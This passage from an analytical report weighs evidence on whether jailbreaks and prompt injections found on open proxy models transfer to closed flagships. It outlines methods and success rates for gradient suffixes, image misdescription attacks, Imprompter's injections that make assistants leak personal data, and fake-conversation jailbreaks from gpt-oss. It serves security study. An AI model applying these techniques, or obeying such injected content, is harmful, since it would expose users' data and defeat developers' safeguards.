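| I-GCG, a 2025 refinement | 30% | 0% | 0% | 4% |
| TAO-Attack | 82% | 8% | 6% | 4% |

The judging was stricter than in 2023. A filter removed replies with stock refusals, GPT-4 Turbo graded the rest, and a person checked those that passed. The test set was more lenient, because it included the 25 requests used in the search. The percentages are all even, which suggests 50 requests in total. If so, 4% is two successes, and the true rate could be anywhere from about 1% to 14%. With so few requests, the differences between methods on the two Gemini models would be too small to distinguish from chance.

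The 82% on GPT-3.5 Turbo is a big improvement over 30%, but that model dates from 2023. The other three models showed no similar improvement, even though TAO-Attack broke Vicuna every time in the group's direct tests on that proxy. If a weak search were the main obstacle to transfer, a better search should have helped on all four targets.

Success rates on these old targets are weak evidence about the closed models of late 2026, and could be too high or too low. Rates on newer models may be lower because developers have had three years to train against suffixes of this kind, and an input filter can spot a string of gibberish fairly easily. But Vicuna 7B is also an old and small proxy, without the preference optimisation that Meade's group found so important. The low rates in the table are for a single suffix built on this one weak proxy, while an attacker in 2026 can build several suffixes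 on several much stronger open models and try each one.

Studies with newer proxies or newer targets have not found much higher success rates, however. Attacks that Du's and Hofer's groups built on Llama and Qwen models succeeded on closed models between less than 2% and 15% of the time. The best estimate for text is therefore that attacks from unrelated open proxies succeed on closed models newer than GPT-3.5 at rates from near zero to about 15%. Attackers who can make many attempts will succeed more often, and how much more depends on how independent the attempts are.

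### Pictures that models misdescribe

Image attacks on closed models have had very different results. In *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs*, Jia, Qin and colleagues (2026) used pairs of photographs, a source and a target. (An MLLM, or multimodal large language model, accepts pictures as well as text.) They changed the source slightly so that a model would describe it as if it were the target, while a person would still see the source.

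A *vision encoder* is the part of a chat model that turns a picture into numbers. Jia's group used five open models as proxies: three versions of CLIP, which learns to match pictures with captions; DINOv2, which learns from pictures alone; and InternVL3-1B, a small model that handles both pictures and text. The search altered the source picture until all five models represented it much as they represented the target picture. It compared the pictures using each encoder's overall summary and smaller patches. It varied the brightness and colour balance during the search so that the attack would not depend on exact pixel values.

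To score an attack, the group asked the closed model to describe the altered source and the target in at most 25 words each. GPT-4o then rated the similarity of the two descriptions from 0 to 1, and a score of 0.5 or more counted as a success. This threshold is meant to show that both descriptions have the same main subject, and a description that gets the details wrong can still pass. Unrelated pictures rarely pass by accident, since one of the weaker earlier methods succeeded only 0.1% of the time under the same scoring.

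The table compares the new method with MPCAttack, the strongest earlier one on average. Each figure comes from the same 1,000 pairs of photographs.

| Closed model | MPCAttack | New method |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 39.0% | 67.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 45.3% | 69.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 25.0% | 55.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 29.9% | 59.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 31.5% | 61.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 62.1% | 74.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 72.4% | 82.2% |
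| Claude Opus 5 | 68.3% | 75.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 67.5% | 78.9% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 67.3% | 77.6% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 71.3% | 81.2% |

Jia's group tested the new method on the three GPT-5.6 models, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash in August 2026, and it averaged 66.7%. Three of those five models come from OpenAI, whose models were the hardest to fool, so giving each company equal weight raises the average to about 72%. These five results are a cleaner test of transfer than those on the six older models. The group had picked some of the method's settings by checking which worked best on the older models, so its attacks on them relied partly on feedback from the targets.

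These attacks make a model misdescribe a picture, so their 66.7% average is less alarming than the same figure would be for a jailbreak. Models don't refuse to describe photographs, so the attacker has no safety training to overcome, and a wrong description is not in itself harmful content. As with prompt injection, the victims are people who rely on the model's output, for example when software uses a model to screen uploads or check a product photo. But the altered picture carries no instruction, and the experiment does not test whether such a picture could get a model to take an action.

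The group allowed each colour value to change by up to 16 on a scale of 0 to 255. Tests by Wang's group suggest that changes this large can cause errors simply by degrading the picture. Degradation is a less likely explanation here, because a degraded photograph of a boat does not normally lead a model to describe the particular street scene that an attacker chose.

Cleaning the picture before it reaches the model helps only somewhat. On 100 pairs and the six older closed models, JPEG compression lowered the average attack success rate from 85.5% to 80.3%, and the most effective cleaner, a trained purification model, lowered it to 58.7%. Without cleaning, the same attack averaged about ten points lower on all 1,000 pairs, so these 100 seem to have been easier than most, and the drops are more informative than the rates themselves.

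### A shared kind of component

These closed models come from three companies, and attacks built on unrelated proxies succeeded against most of them more than two-thirds of the time. A likely reason is that vision encoders do similar jobs and so learn similar representations. Any encoder has to place two photographs of dogs near each other, for example. If five encoders with different designs and training data represent an altered photograph as similar to the target, a sixth probably will too. This applies Ilyas and colleagues' argument about shared features to the vision encoder, which is probably the part that differs least between companies' models.

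The results give some reason to think that a shared maker adds little to an attack's success. OpenAI created CLIP, the model behind three of the five proxies, so GPT models should have been the easiest targets if the maker mattered much, but they were the hardest. Among open targets, attacks succeeded 87.1% of the time on InternVL3-78B, a much larger relative of one of the proxies, and 88.5% of the time on LLaVA 1.6, which is from a different group but uses a CLIP image encoder. Neither comparison is controlled. OpenAI published CLIP in 2021 and may use something quite different in its current models, and the companies don't disclose their vision encoders. Jia and colleagues also always used all five proxies together, so their main results don't show how much each one contributed.

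Schaeffer's group found that image jailbreaks hardly transferred even between models that shared an image encoder. This is compatible with Jia's finding because a jailbreak has to control more of the model than a misdescription does. To cause a misdescription, an attacker only has to make the encoder misrepresent the image, and the language model then works normally from the wrong information. A jailbreak also has to change what the language model does, and language models differ in how they process the encoder's output. Jia's attacks target meaning that several encoders share, whereas Schaeffer's targeted the output of particular language models.

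The attack method also made a large difference. With the same five proxies, the same six older closed models and the same limit on changes to the picture, earlier methods had average success rates from 0.1% to 58.9%, and the new one averaged 75.0%. Researchers who compared related and unrelated proxies using one of the weakest methods would have found almost no successful attacks with either, and might have concluded that image attacks on closed models don't transfer.

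Unrelated encoders already succeed about 75% of the time, so even a perfect sibling could add no more than about 25 percentage points to this kind of attack. In text attacks, unrelated proxies rarely succeed, so a sibling that raised success from 4% to 30% would change what an attacker could do.

### Anthropic's lower figures

Claude 2 resisted the 2023 suffixes far better than any other closed model, with an attack success rate of at most 2.1%. Zou and colleagues offered two explanations besides better safety training. Vicuna was trained on ChatGPT's outputs, not Claude's, so it may have been a poor proxy for Anthropic's models. A content filter also seemed to block some requests before they reached Claude.

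The filter probably doesn't explain the results in the table. Zou's group observed it in Claude's chat interface but not in the API, and the tests probably used the API, since the group reports setting Claude's sampling options, which users normally do through an API.

The distance between Claude and Vicuna can't be the whole explanation either. Claude 1 came from the same company and was no closer to Vicuna, yet the four suffixes together broke it on 47.9% of requests, about as often as GPT-4. The difference between Claude 1 and Claude 2 was most likely how Anthropic trained them to resist attacks. That would also fit the Gray Swan AI contest, in which Claude Opus 4.5 was the hardest model to hijack. Contestants wrote their attacks by hand, so the attacks didn't depend on a proxy resembling the target, unlike those found by gradient search.

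More recent transfer studies add little to the comparison. TAO-Attack's four closed targets came from OpenAI and Google, as did the three that Du's group attacked. Hofer's injections almost never worked on either GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the results don't show which model is more vulnerable.

On images, the order is reversed. The new method succeeded against Claude Opus 5 in 75.6% of attempts and against the three GPT-5.6 models in 58.9% on average. MPCAttack showed a wider gap, with 68.3% on Opus 5 and 28.8% on the GPT-5.6 models. Anthropic's models are evidently not hard to attack in general. Training a model to refuse harmful requests and ignore planted instructions does nothing to stop its vision encoder from mistaking one picture for another. Claude's language model may still differ more than GPT's from the open models that attackers use as proxies.

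Zou's group proposed testing that idea by training a proxy on Claude's answers, and began to do so. Of the suffixes it compared, the one built on LLaMA models trained on Claude's outputs had the highest average success across a set of closed models. The chart shows only that average, so the gain may have been specific to Claude, as the idea predicts, or may have extended to the other models. If it extended to all of them, the training probably improved the proxy for reasons unrelated to resembling Claude.

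## Attacks on closed models from open models by the same maker

Text attacks built on unrelated open models have mostly had success rates between near zero and about 15% against closed models newer than GPT-3.5. Some attacks built on sibling models have done much better. Injections built on open models from Mistral and from the makers of ChatGLM, a Chinese chat service, worked on those companies' own products about 80% of the time, and jailbreaks found on gpt-oss-120b worked on GPT-5 70% of the time. But those jailbreaks also worked on a Google model 70% of the time, so their success on GPT-5 may be largely unrelated to the shared maker.

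### Personal data from LeChat and ChatGLM

*Imprompter* (Fu, Li et al., 2024) presents prompt injections for chat assistants that can use tools. A user triggers the attack by copying the prompt from a website, or by asking the assistant to read a page or email that contains it. The prompt looks like gibberish, so the user can't tell what it does. In the main demonstration, the assistant picked personal details out of the conversation and sent them to the attacker's server, while the user saw an empty reply.

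The group found the injections with an extension of GCG, a gradient search that requires a model's weights. To attack LeChat, Mistral's chat product, they used the open 12-billion-parameter Mistral-Nemo. To attack ChatGLM, they used the open GLM-4-9B. They also attacked an assistant they had built around Llama 3.1 70B, which is not a closed product.

This goal is harder than a jailbreak because the model had to write a complete tool command in exactly the right format, with details that differed between conversations. In a jailbreak, the search can concentrate on the opening words of the reply.

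On LeChat, the injection triggered the command every time, with a precision of about 80%. Precision normally means the share of extracted items that are correct, so about eight of every ten details the assistant sent out would be genuine. The "nearly 80% success rate" in the paper's abstract appears to be this figure, which doesn't measure how many personal details the assistant missed. Fu's group reports transfer above 80% across the products.

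The injections worked almost as well on the products as on the open models, where they produced a correct command at least 80% of the time, again with a precision of about 80%. Attacks rarely transfer this well, even to briefly fine-tuned copies of the proxy like those in Tan's experiments.

The attacks most likely transferred because the products ran models very close to the open ones. Fu's group describes Mistral-Nemo and GLM-4-9B as the open versions of the models underlying the two products, and points out that many companies build products on open weights. The production weights are not public, so outsiders can't check how close they were. If LeChat ran a lightly modified Mistral-Nemo, the experiment was an attack on a near-copy and is weak evidence about attacks on a flagship that is larger than its open sibling and separately trained. The search may also have contributed, since it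 looked for one injection that worked across many conversations and so was less likely to overfit.

The headline results pair each product with an open model from its own maker, so they don't show whether an unrelated model would have worked as well. That comparison would be hard to run fairly because each product has its own format for tool commands, and a model trained on that format produces it more readily than one that was not. An unrelated proxy would therefore start at a disadvantage even if it resembled the target in every other way. Sharing a command format matters for injections but not for ordinary jailbreaks, and a developer that releases the weights of a tool-using model also reveals that format.

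### Forty attacks from gpt-oss-120b

*ContextualJailbreak* (Rodríguez Béjar, Braghin and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct test of gpt-oss against OpenAI's closed models. It treats gpt-oss as a black box, without using gradients. One language model writes a fake conversation that ends in a harmful request. The conversation includes replies that the target never gave, which make it look as if the target has already been cooperating. The target answers the request, and another model scores the answer for harm. The writing model then sees the highest-scoring conversations as examples for its next attempt.

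The group used 50 harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard test set, covering chemical and biological weapons, cybercrime, other illegal activity, misinformation and harassment. Scores run from 0 for a refusal to 5 for a detailed guide that a novice could follow. A score of 4 means nearly complete instructions that a competent person could carry out with a little more research.

When the group sent the requests to gpt-oss-120b without any fake conversation, no answer scored 4 or more. With up to 100 attempts per request, the search reached a score of at least 4 on 90% of the requests and a score of 5 on 72%. With 10 attempts per request, it reached at least 4 on only 40%.

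The group then took 40 conversations that had scored 5 on gpt-oss-120b and sent them unchanged to five closed models. The intervals in the table are calculated from the counts.

| Target | Maker | Score of 4 or 5, out of 40 | 95% interval | Score of 5 | Complete refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | OpenAI | 36 (90%) | 77–96% | 11 | 0 |
| GPT-5 | OpenAI | 28 (70%) | 55–82% | 7 | 4 |
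| Gemini 3 Flash | Google | 28 (70%) | 55–82% | 9 | 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Anthropic | 7 (17.5%) | 9–32% | 3 | 26 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Anthropic | 6 (15%) | 7–29% | 2 | 25 |

Of these targets, GPT-5 best fits the description of a flagship with an open sibling, because OpenAI released it in the same month as gpt-oss. A 70% success rate without any adaptation is high, but it depends on the threshold. All 40 conversations had scored 5 on gpt-oss-120b, and only seven scored 5 on GPT-5.

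Although gpt-oss is unrelated to Gemini 3 Flash, the attacks worked as well on that model as on GPT-5. Their success rate is also far above the 15% reached by other text attacks from unrelated proxies. Most of those other attacks were token strings found by gradient search, whereas the gpt-oss attacks were conversations in ordinary language. The usual low rates are therefore a poor guide to how well readable attacks transfer from unrelated proxies.

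The Claude models resisted most of the attacks, and the larger Opus did no better than Sonnet. Rodríguez Béjar's group attributes Claude's lower failure rate to Anthropic's safety training. Being unrelated to gpt-oss doesn't explain the difference, because Google's model is also unrelated and failed four times as often. The comparison isn't entirely fair to the other companies, since Opus 4.7 is at least half a year newer than GPT-5, and outsiders don't know what safeguards surrounded each model.

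In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) ran the same automated attack method separately on each OpenAI model, without transferring attacks between models. It succeeded more than 80% of the time on o4-mini and both gpt-oss models, but 17% to 52% of the time on the GPT-5 series. gpt-oss therefore seems to share a weakness with OpenAI's older closed models that is smaller in GPT-5.

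### How large a sibling effect 40 attacks could hide

GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash had identical success rates, which might seem to rule out any advantage from relatedness. With 40 attacks per target, the result is too imprecise for that. The standard error of the difference between two rates of 70% is

√(0.7 × 0.3 / 40 + 0.7 × 0.3 / 40) ≈ 0.10

and the 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way. The true success rate on GPT-5 could therefore be up to about 20 percentage points above or below the rate on Gemini, and a relatedness effect smaller than that would not show. Reliably distinguishing 70% from 80% would take about 290 attacks on each target.

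The effective sample may be smaller than 40. The search stops working on a request once an answer scores 5, which happened on 36 of 50 requests (72%), so the other conversations in the set of 40 presumably repeat some of those requests or come from another run. Two attacks that seek the same harmful content tend to succeed or fail together, so they provide less information than two independent attacks. The published scores for GPT-5 also add up to 39, not 40. However, the group sent the same attacks to every target, so comparing results attack by attack could be somewhat more precise than comparing totals.

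A larger sample would not be enough to show whether a sibling model gives an advantage, because GPT-5 may be harder to attack than Gemini 3 Flash. If it is, equal attack success rates would hide a sibling's advantage.

Some evidence suggests that GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash are about equally easy to break. Rodríguez Béjar's group cites another team that tuned attacks to each model directly and reported success rates of at least 90% on both. Dividing the transfer rate by the direct rate, as Wang's group did for image classifiers, gives at most 78% for each model. A large relatedness effect therefore seems unlikely, but the evidence is weak because the two teams used different methods and rates close to 100% hide differences in difficulty.

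The group also ran its search on Qwen3 8B and Llama 3.1 70B and broke both on every request. Sending those attack conversations to GPT-5 would have shown whether gpt-oss was a better proxy than unrelated models, but the group sent the closed models only the attacks from gpt-oss-120b.

There is also no baseline for the closed models. On gpt-oss-120b, the original harmful requests never scored 4 or more. When the group sent only the last message of its conversations, without the fake history, 48% scored 4 or more, apparently because the search had reworded the request. Adding the history raised this to 90%. Some of the success on GPT-5 and GPT-4o mini may likewise come from milder wording that those models would have answered anyway.

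Another weakness is that the same model, gpt-oss-120b, served as the judge for all the replies, both during the search and on the closed models. A search that keeps whatever this judge scores 5 will collect conversations with both harmful answers and answers the judge overrates. If GPT-5 gives an answer similar to an overrated one, the judge will probably overrate it too. The group acknowledges that its judge may be biased and leaves checks by people and other models for future work.

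API results may not carry over to the company's app. The attack works best when the attacker can submit a conversation with invented model replies, but app users normally write only their own messages. When the group put the same content into a single user message, the share of gpt-oss-120b's answers that scored 4 or more fell from 90% to 72%, and the share that scored 5 fell from 74% to 38%.

### The two gpt-oss models as proxies for each other

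The same study includes the control missing from the closed-model test, but only for open models. The group took the conversations found on each of its four open models and tried them on the other three. The table gives the percentage that scored 4 or more.

| Attacks found on | Tried on Qwen3 8B | Tried on gpt-oss-20b | Tried on Llama 3.1 70B | Tried on gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | – | 16 | 64 | 2 |
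| gpt-oss-20b | 82 | – | 70 | 24 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 92 | 8 | – | 6 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 70 | 72 | 46 | – |

Each gpt-oss model was much more vulnerable to attacks from its sibling than to attacks from other companies' models. On gpt-oss-20b, attacks from gpt-oss-120b succeeded 72% of the time, compared with 16% for Qwen's and 8% for Llama's. On gpt-oss-120b, attacks from gpt-oss-20b succeeded 24% of the time, compared with 2% for Qwen's and 6% for Llama's.

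Rodríguez Béjar and colleagues explain the table mainly by how hard each model is to break. Attacks found on a harder model tend to work on easier ones, and the gpt-oss models were the hardest of the four. Difficulty is not the whole explanation, because attacks from gpt-oss were not the best everywhere. On Qwen3 8B, attacks from Llama did better than those from either gpt-oss model. On Llama, attacks from Qwen, the easiest model to break, did better than those from gpt-oss-120b.

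As in the invented example with Gemma and Qwen, a second target can separate relatedness from the general strength of a proxy's attacks. For a sibling proxy S, an outside proxy O, the related target T and a target U unrelated to either proxy,

r = (S's rate on T / O's rate on T) ÷ (S's rate on U / O's rate on U)

The first fraction is the sibling's apparent advantage, and the second is how much stronger its attacks are in general. The table has enough data for four such calculations.

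| Related target (T) | Sibling proxy (S) | Outside proxy (O) | Unrelated target (U) | r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | gpt-oss-120b | Qwen3 8B | Llama 3.1 70B | (72/16) ÷ (46/64) = 6.3 |
| gpt-oss-20b | gpt-oss-120b | Llama 3.1 70B | Qwen3 8B | (72/8) ÷ (70/92) = 11.8 |
| gpt-oss-120b | gpt-oss-20b | Qwen3 8B | Llama 3.1 70B | (24/2) ÷ (70/64) = 11.0 |
| gpt-oss-120b | gpt-oss-20b | Llama 3.1 70B | Qwen3 8B | (24/6) ÷ (82/92) = 4.5 |

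Relatedness multiplied the success rate by roughly 4 to 12. The individual figures are rough. All the percentages are even, which suggests 50 conversations per cell, so the 2% would be a single success. But relatedness raised the success rate in all four calculations, and the gap between 72% and 16% is far too large to be chance.

This result is surprising for attacks written in ordinary language. If they exploited only what all chat models have in common, they would transfer no better between siblings than between unrelated models. The two gpt-oss models must share something more specific, most likely their safety training, since OpenAI used the same method for both. This comparison also avoids the problem with Hofer's, where all the unrelated targets were closed models.

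The effect may be much weaker between gpt-oss and GPT-5. The two gpt-oss models came out together and have almost everything in common except size, while OpenAI has not said what either shares with GPT-5. As a proxy, gpt-oss-120b did equally well against GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash. If relatedness multiplied success on GPT-5 by even 4, unrelated proxies would succeed there at most 17.5% of the time, and GPT-5 would have to be about four times as hard to break as Gemini 3 Flash. That is possible, but the simpler reading is that most of what makes the gpt-oss models good proxies for each other doesn't extend to GPT-5.

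The proxy's size also matters. Attacks transferred from gpt-oss-120b to the smaller gpt-oss-20b three times as often as in the other direction, where the rate was 24%. An attacker is usually trying to transfer attacks upward, because a flagship is stronger than its open sibling. The 70% rate on GPT-5 came from gpt-oss-120b, the tougher of the two open models, and an attacker whose hardware could run only gpt-oss-20b would probably have done worse.

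### Gemma as a proxy for Gemini

Another pair to test is Google's open Gemma and closed Gemini. *Less Diverse, Less Safe* (Nahin, Askari and colleagues, 2025) includes both in a study of *test-time scaling*, in which a system generates several answers to a question and selects the best. This works well when the candidate answers differ. The paper's attack searches for inputs that make the candidates alike and steers them towards compliance, so the selection step has no refusals to choose from.

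The researchers built attacks on four open models, using requests from AdvBench, and tried the successful ones on four closed models: Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and o3-mini. Gemma 3 27B was the only proxy that shared a maker with any of the closed models. Unlike in the gpt-oss study, the same closed models faced attacks from all four proxies. The table shows how often the attacks succeeded on the proxies, with two methods of selecting an answer. In best-of-eight, a separate model picks from eight answers. In tree search, the system repeatedly criticises and rewrites its answers.

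| Proxy | Maker | Best-of-eight | Tree search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | Alibaba | 99.5% | 100% |
| Mistral 7B | Mistral | 97.6% | 100% |
| Gemma 3 27B | Google | 92.6% | 98.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Meta | 46.5% | 96.7% |

Attacks from Llama 3.1 8B had the highest average success on the closed models, although none of them share a maker with Llama. Gemini 2.5 Flash was the easiest closed target and o3-mini the hardest, with no proxy's attacks succeeding against o3-mini more than 34% of the time. Nahin's group also counts Gemma among the better proxies and, like Rodríguez Béjar's group, explains the ranking by how hard each proxy was to break.

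The result is mild evidence against a large advantage for siblings. Two of the four closed targets were Gemini models, which are related to Gemma, but Gemma had a lower average than Llama. The average could still hide a real effect if Gemma's attacks did better than Llama's on the two Gemini models and much worse on the two OpenAI models. The group compares only the averages and doesn't discuss whether Gemma's attacks worked better on Gemini. Llama was also the hardest proxy to break, so the comparison, like Hofer's, mixes relatedness with difficulty, this time to the sibling's disadvantage.

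Two example requests suggest that the quality of the attacks mattered. On both, the attack from Llama got past o3-mini and the attacks from the other proxies failed. Nahin and colleagues noticed that attacks from Gemma often brought in unrelated subject matter, and they think reasoning models detect the inconsistency and refuse. If so, the search on Gemma produced flawed attacks, and a better search might change the ranking of the proxies.

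The success rates may also be too high, because the group says it measured success much as the GCG and AutoDAN papers did, and the GCG paper relied mainly on a lenient check for stock refusals. Still, four outside safety classifiers, two from Meta and two from OpenAI, missed an average of about 82% of the attacks built on Llama with best-of-eight selection. The classifier that missed the most was one of OpenAI's, so here too the proxy's maker did not predict which classifier the attacks would evade most often.

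Google has since replaced both Gemma 3 and Gemini 2.5, so these results are at least one generation out of date. None of the studies described here tested Muse Glimmer against Muse Spark, or an open Qwen model against the closed Qwen3-Max. A relatedness effect seems most likely for the Muse pair, because Meta distilled Muse Glimmer from Muse Spark and Angell's experiments show that training a proxy on a target's answers improves it.

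### Whether related models respond alike to changes in the input

The studies above count successful attacks. A proxy can also be judged by whether it responds to changes in its input as the target does, since gradient attacks rely on that similarity. An outsider can't compute a flagship's gradient, but *Surrogate Fidelity* (Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues, 2026) describes a substitute for it that needs only the probabilities some APIs return. The researchers, who work at Meta, wanted to find out when an open model can explain a closed model's behaviour, and they did not test attacks.

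They gave each model a passage and a yes-or-no question, and recorded how strongly it favoured one answer:

ℓ(x) = log P(yes | x) − log P(no | x)

They then deleted one sentence at a time and recorded how much ℓ changed. A large change means the model was relying on that sentence. For each pair of models, agreement on answers is the squared correlation between their values of ℓ, and agreement on reasons is the squared correlation between the changes. A value of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none.

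Here is an invented example with a three-sentence passage on which both models answer yes:

| Sentence deleted | Change in ℓ, model A | Change in ℓ, model B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 0.1 | 1.8 |
| 3 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The two models give the same answer for different reasons, so an attacker who used model A as a proxy for model B would alter the wrong sentence.

The group compared 11 models from the Llama, Qwen, GPT and Gemini families. On 3,270 questions, the median agreement across all pairs was 0.72 on answers and 0.45 on reasons. Models agree on answers partly because both know the right one. Agreement on answers falls to 0.50 among questions whose correct answer is "yes" and to 0.41 among those whose correct answer is "no". Agreement on reasons stays at about 0.43 in both groups.

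A correlation is the cosine between two lists of numbers after subtracting each list's average, which allows a loose comparison with gradient alignment theory. A squared correlation of 0.45 corresponds to a cosine of about 0.67. By Demontis's formula, one small attack step using a proxy aligned that well would have about two-thirds of the effect of a step using the target's own weights. This estimate is probably too optimistic for language models, because attackers change individual tokens, and agreement on reasons fell to 0.17 when Chlenski's group deleted single words instead of sentences. Shuffling the sentence results at random still gave 0.175, so low values of the measure are hard to distinguish from no agreement.

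Sharing a maker increased agreement between some pairs of models. Llama 3.1 70B and Llama 3.3 70B, two versions of one model, agreed far more than most pairs, at 0.96 on answers and 0.83 on reasons. Qwen2.5 7B and 14B reached 0.80 on answers and 0.56 on reasons. But the smallest Qwen model agreed little with the larger Qwen models or with any other model. Llama 3.3 70B matched GPT-4o's answers as closely as OpenAI's GPT-4.1 did (0.85 and 0.84).

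Open models were about as similar to closed ones as they were to one another, with a median agreement on reasons of 0.40 in both cases. The group studied Alibaba's Qwen2.5 14B as GPT-4o's best open stand-in. On a third of the questions, one sentence strongly supported Qwen's answer. For those questions, Qwen identified the sentence that mattered most to GPT-4o 82% of the time, compared with 29% for chance and 63% for a word-overlap rule, such as picking the sentence that shares the most words with the question. On the remaining questions, Qwen's rate was 47%.

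These figures support choosing a proxy by its measured behaviour rather than its maker, but they are limited evidence about attacks. Answering questions about a passage is a different task from refusing a harmful request, and two models could weigh evidence alike and still refuse for different reasons. The study also didn't include gpt-oss or Gemma, so it has no pair of an open sibling and a closed model from the same company. It left out GPT-5 and Claude because they don't return the probabilities the method needs. This protects them a little, since an attacker can't use the same measurements to pick the open model that most resembles them.

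## What a proxy adds when the closed model can be attacked directly

Anyone with an account can attack a flagship directly by sending requests, reading the replies and adjusting the next attempt. An open sibling adds something only if it gets results that direct queries don't, or gets them with less effort or risk. In most published tests, direct attacks have done better than attacks transferred from a proxy. A proxy's main advantage is probably privacy, which matters more when developers are better at catching people who make repeated attempts.

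### Gradients, automated search and people

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. Most of these defences had near-zero attack success rates in their original evaluations. The researchers adapted their attacks to each defence and succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them.

Gradient search was the least useful of the group's methods. The group calls it unreliable for language models and used it against only one defence, where it succeeded 96% of the time. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for writing successful attacks, reached 98% on the same defence. Hofer's group had a similar result on Qwen3-4B, where a query-only search beat gradient search 45.2% to 24.1%.

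For prompt injections, Nasr's group mostly used an automated search in which a language model rewrites earlier attempts based on the target's responses, with up to 800 queries per scenario. The search found a working injection in 75% of scenarios on GPT-5 mini, with a median of 58 queries per success, and in every scenario on Gemini 2.5 Pro, with a median of 13. A fixed injection, not adapted to the target, succeeded 30% of the time on Gemini and never on GPT-5 mini.

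The same group also ran a contest with more than 500 participants. At least one participant broke each of the 29 scenarios that the automated search also attempted, while the search broke 69% of them. This comparison favors the participants, because many of them tried independently and the search had only one run per scenario. Of the three participants who attempted all 29 scenarios, the best broke 75% and the other two did worse than the search.

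| Route | Target | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient search on an unrelated open proxy (Hofer) | GPT-5 mini | Below 2% of runs |
| Readable jailbreaks found on gpt-oss-120b (Rodríguez Béjar) | GPT-5 | 70% of 40 attacks |
| Automated search by queries (Nasr) | GPT-5 mini | 75% of scenarios |
| Best single contestant (Nasr) | Several models, some with defences | 75% of 29 scenarios |
| All contestants together (Nasr) | The same | 100% of 29 scenarios |

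The rows measure different things. Hofer's figure is the share of individual runs that worked, while Nasr's search counted a scenario as broken after one success in 800 queries. Jailbreaks are a different problem from injections. But the first and third rows concern the same target in the same simulated environment, and the large gap between them suggests that someone with an account would gain little from gradient attacks built on a small unrelated model.

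The gpt-oss result is the strongest evidence for using a proxy, because those jailbreaks worked on GPT-5 without any trial and error on it. Tuning attacks directly on GPT-5 reportedly works even more often, so the proxy's advantage was that it reduced the number of queries to GPT-5. None of these studies measured how many queries an attacker saves by starting a direct search from attacks that worked on an open sibling.

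### Open models as authors of attacks

An open model can also help by writing the attacks. In *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) had language models try to jailbreak other language models, using four existing methods that need only queries to the target. Models with safety training usually refuse to write attacks, so they first retrained 22 open models to stop refusing. They tested more than 600 attacker-target pairs on 50 harmful requests, with up to 25 attempts per request. The 29 targets included closed models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic.

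The group measured each model's general ability with MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice test. An attacker's average success over all targets rose almost in a straight line with its score. (The paper gives the correlation as above 0.88 in one place and above 0.84 in another.) Success fell steeply once the target was more capable than the attacker. For a typical target, the group fitted the formula

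logit(success) = 1.73 × [logit(a) − logit(t)] − 0.79

where *a* and *t* are the attacker's and the target's scores, and logit(p) = ln[p / (1 − p)]. The table shows what the formula predicts for a target that scores 80%.

| Attacker's score | Predicted success on the target |
|---|---|
| 50% | 4% |
| 62% | 9% |
| 70% | 15% |
| 80% | 31% |
| 90% | 65% |

The strongest attacker in the study scored about 62%, so the lower rows assume that the trend continues beyond that score. Four early Llama models were exceptions to the trend, resisting attacks much better than their scores predicted. The group attributes this to unusually heavy safety training.

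By this formula, a stronger open model raises the risk to every closed model, whoever made it. The formula doesn't account for whether the two models share a maker, yet a version fitted to Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models predicted results on closed models from Google and OpenAI well. An open sibling used as the attacker therefore adds to the risk only if it attacks better than the open models already available. The gap between open and closed models is also fairly small. *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), covers models released up to October 2025 and puts open models four to eight months behind closed ones.

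### What moved between models in public contests

Gray Swan AI has run two large contests in which people tried to make AI agents misbehave. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes the first, and Dziemian and colleagues describe the second.

| Report on the contest | Participants | Attempts | Successes | Successes per 100 attempts | Models | Scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
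| 2025 | Almost 2,000 | 1.8 million | Over 62,000 | 3.4 | 22 | 44 |
| 2026 | 464 | About 272,000 | 8,648 | 3.2 | 13 | 41 |

In the 2025 contest, participants broke every model in every scenario. The organisers then tried successful attacks from each model on the others and found that models from one developer tended to share weaknesses. Their examples, Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, and GPT-4o and GPT-4.5, are all closed models. One attack, with only the harmful task changed, worked in 58%, 50% and 45% of scenarios on three Google models, and in 33% on both Cohere's Command R and Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. The higher rates on the Google models may reflect shared weaknesses, but the organisers chose that attack to show how widely a single attack can work, and the Google models may just have been easier to break.

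Attacks from the contest also worked on models that weren't in it. The organisers selected 4,700 successful attacks and ran them on 19 models, including two new ones, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini. One attack per scenario broke 20% to 60% of scenarios, depending on the model, and ten attacks broke nearly all of them on most models. An attacker can therefore reuse old attacks on a new flagship. The selected attacks were found on models from several developers, so the result doesn't show whether those found on the new models' siblings worked better.

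The 2026 contest provides stronger evidence that some attacks work whether or not the models are related. One contestant wrote 63 nearly identical attacks that together succeeded in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. An attacker who has attacks like these gains little from an open sibling.

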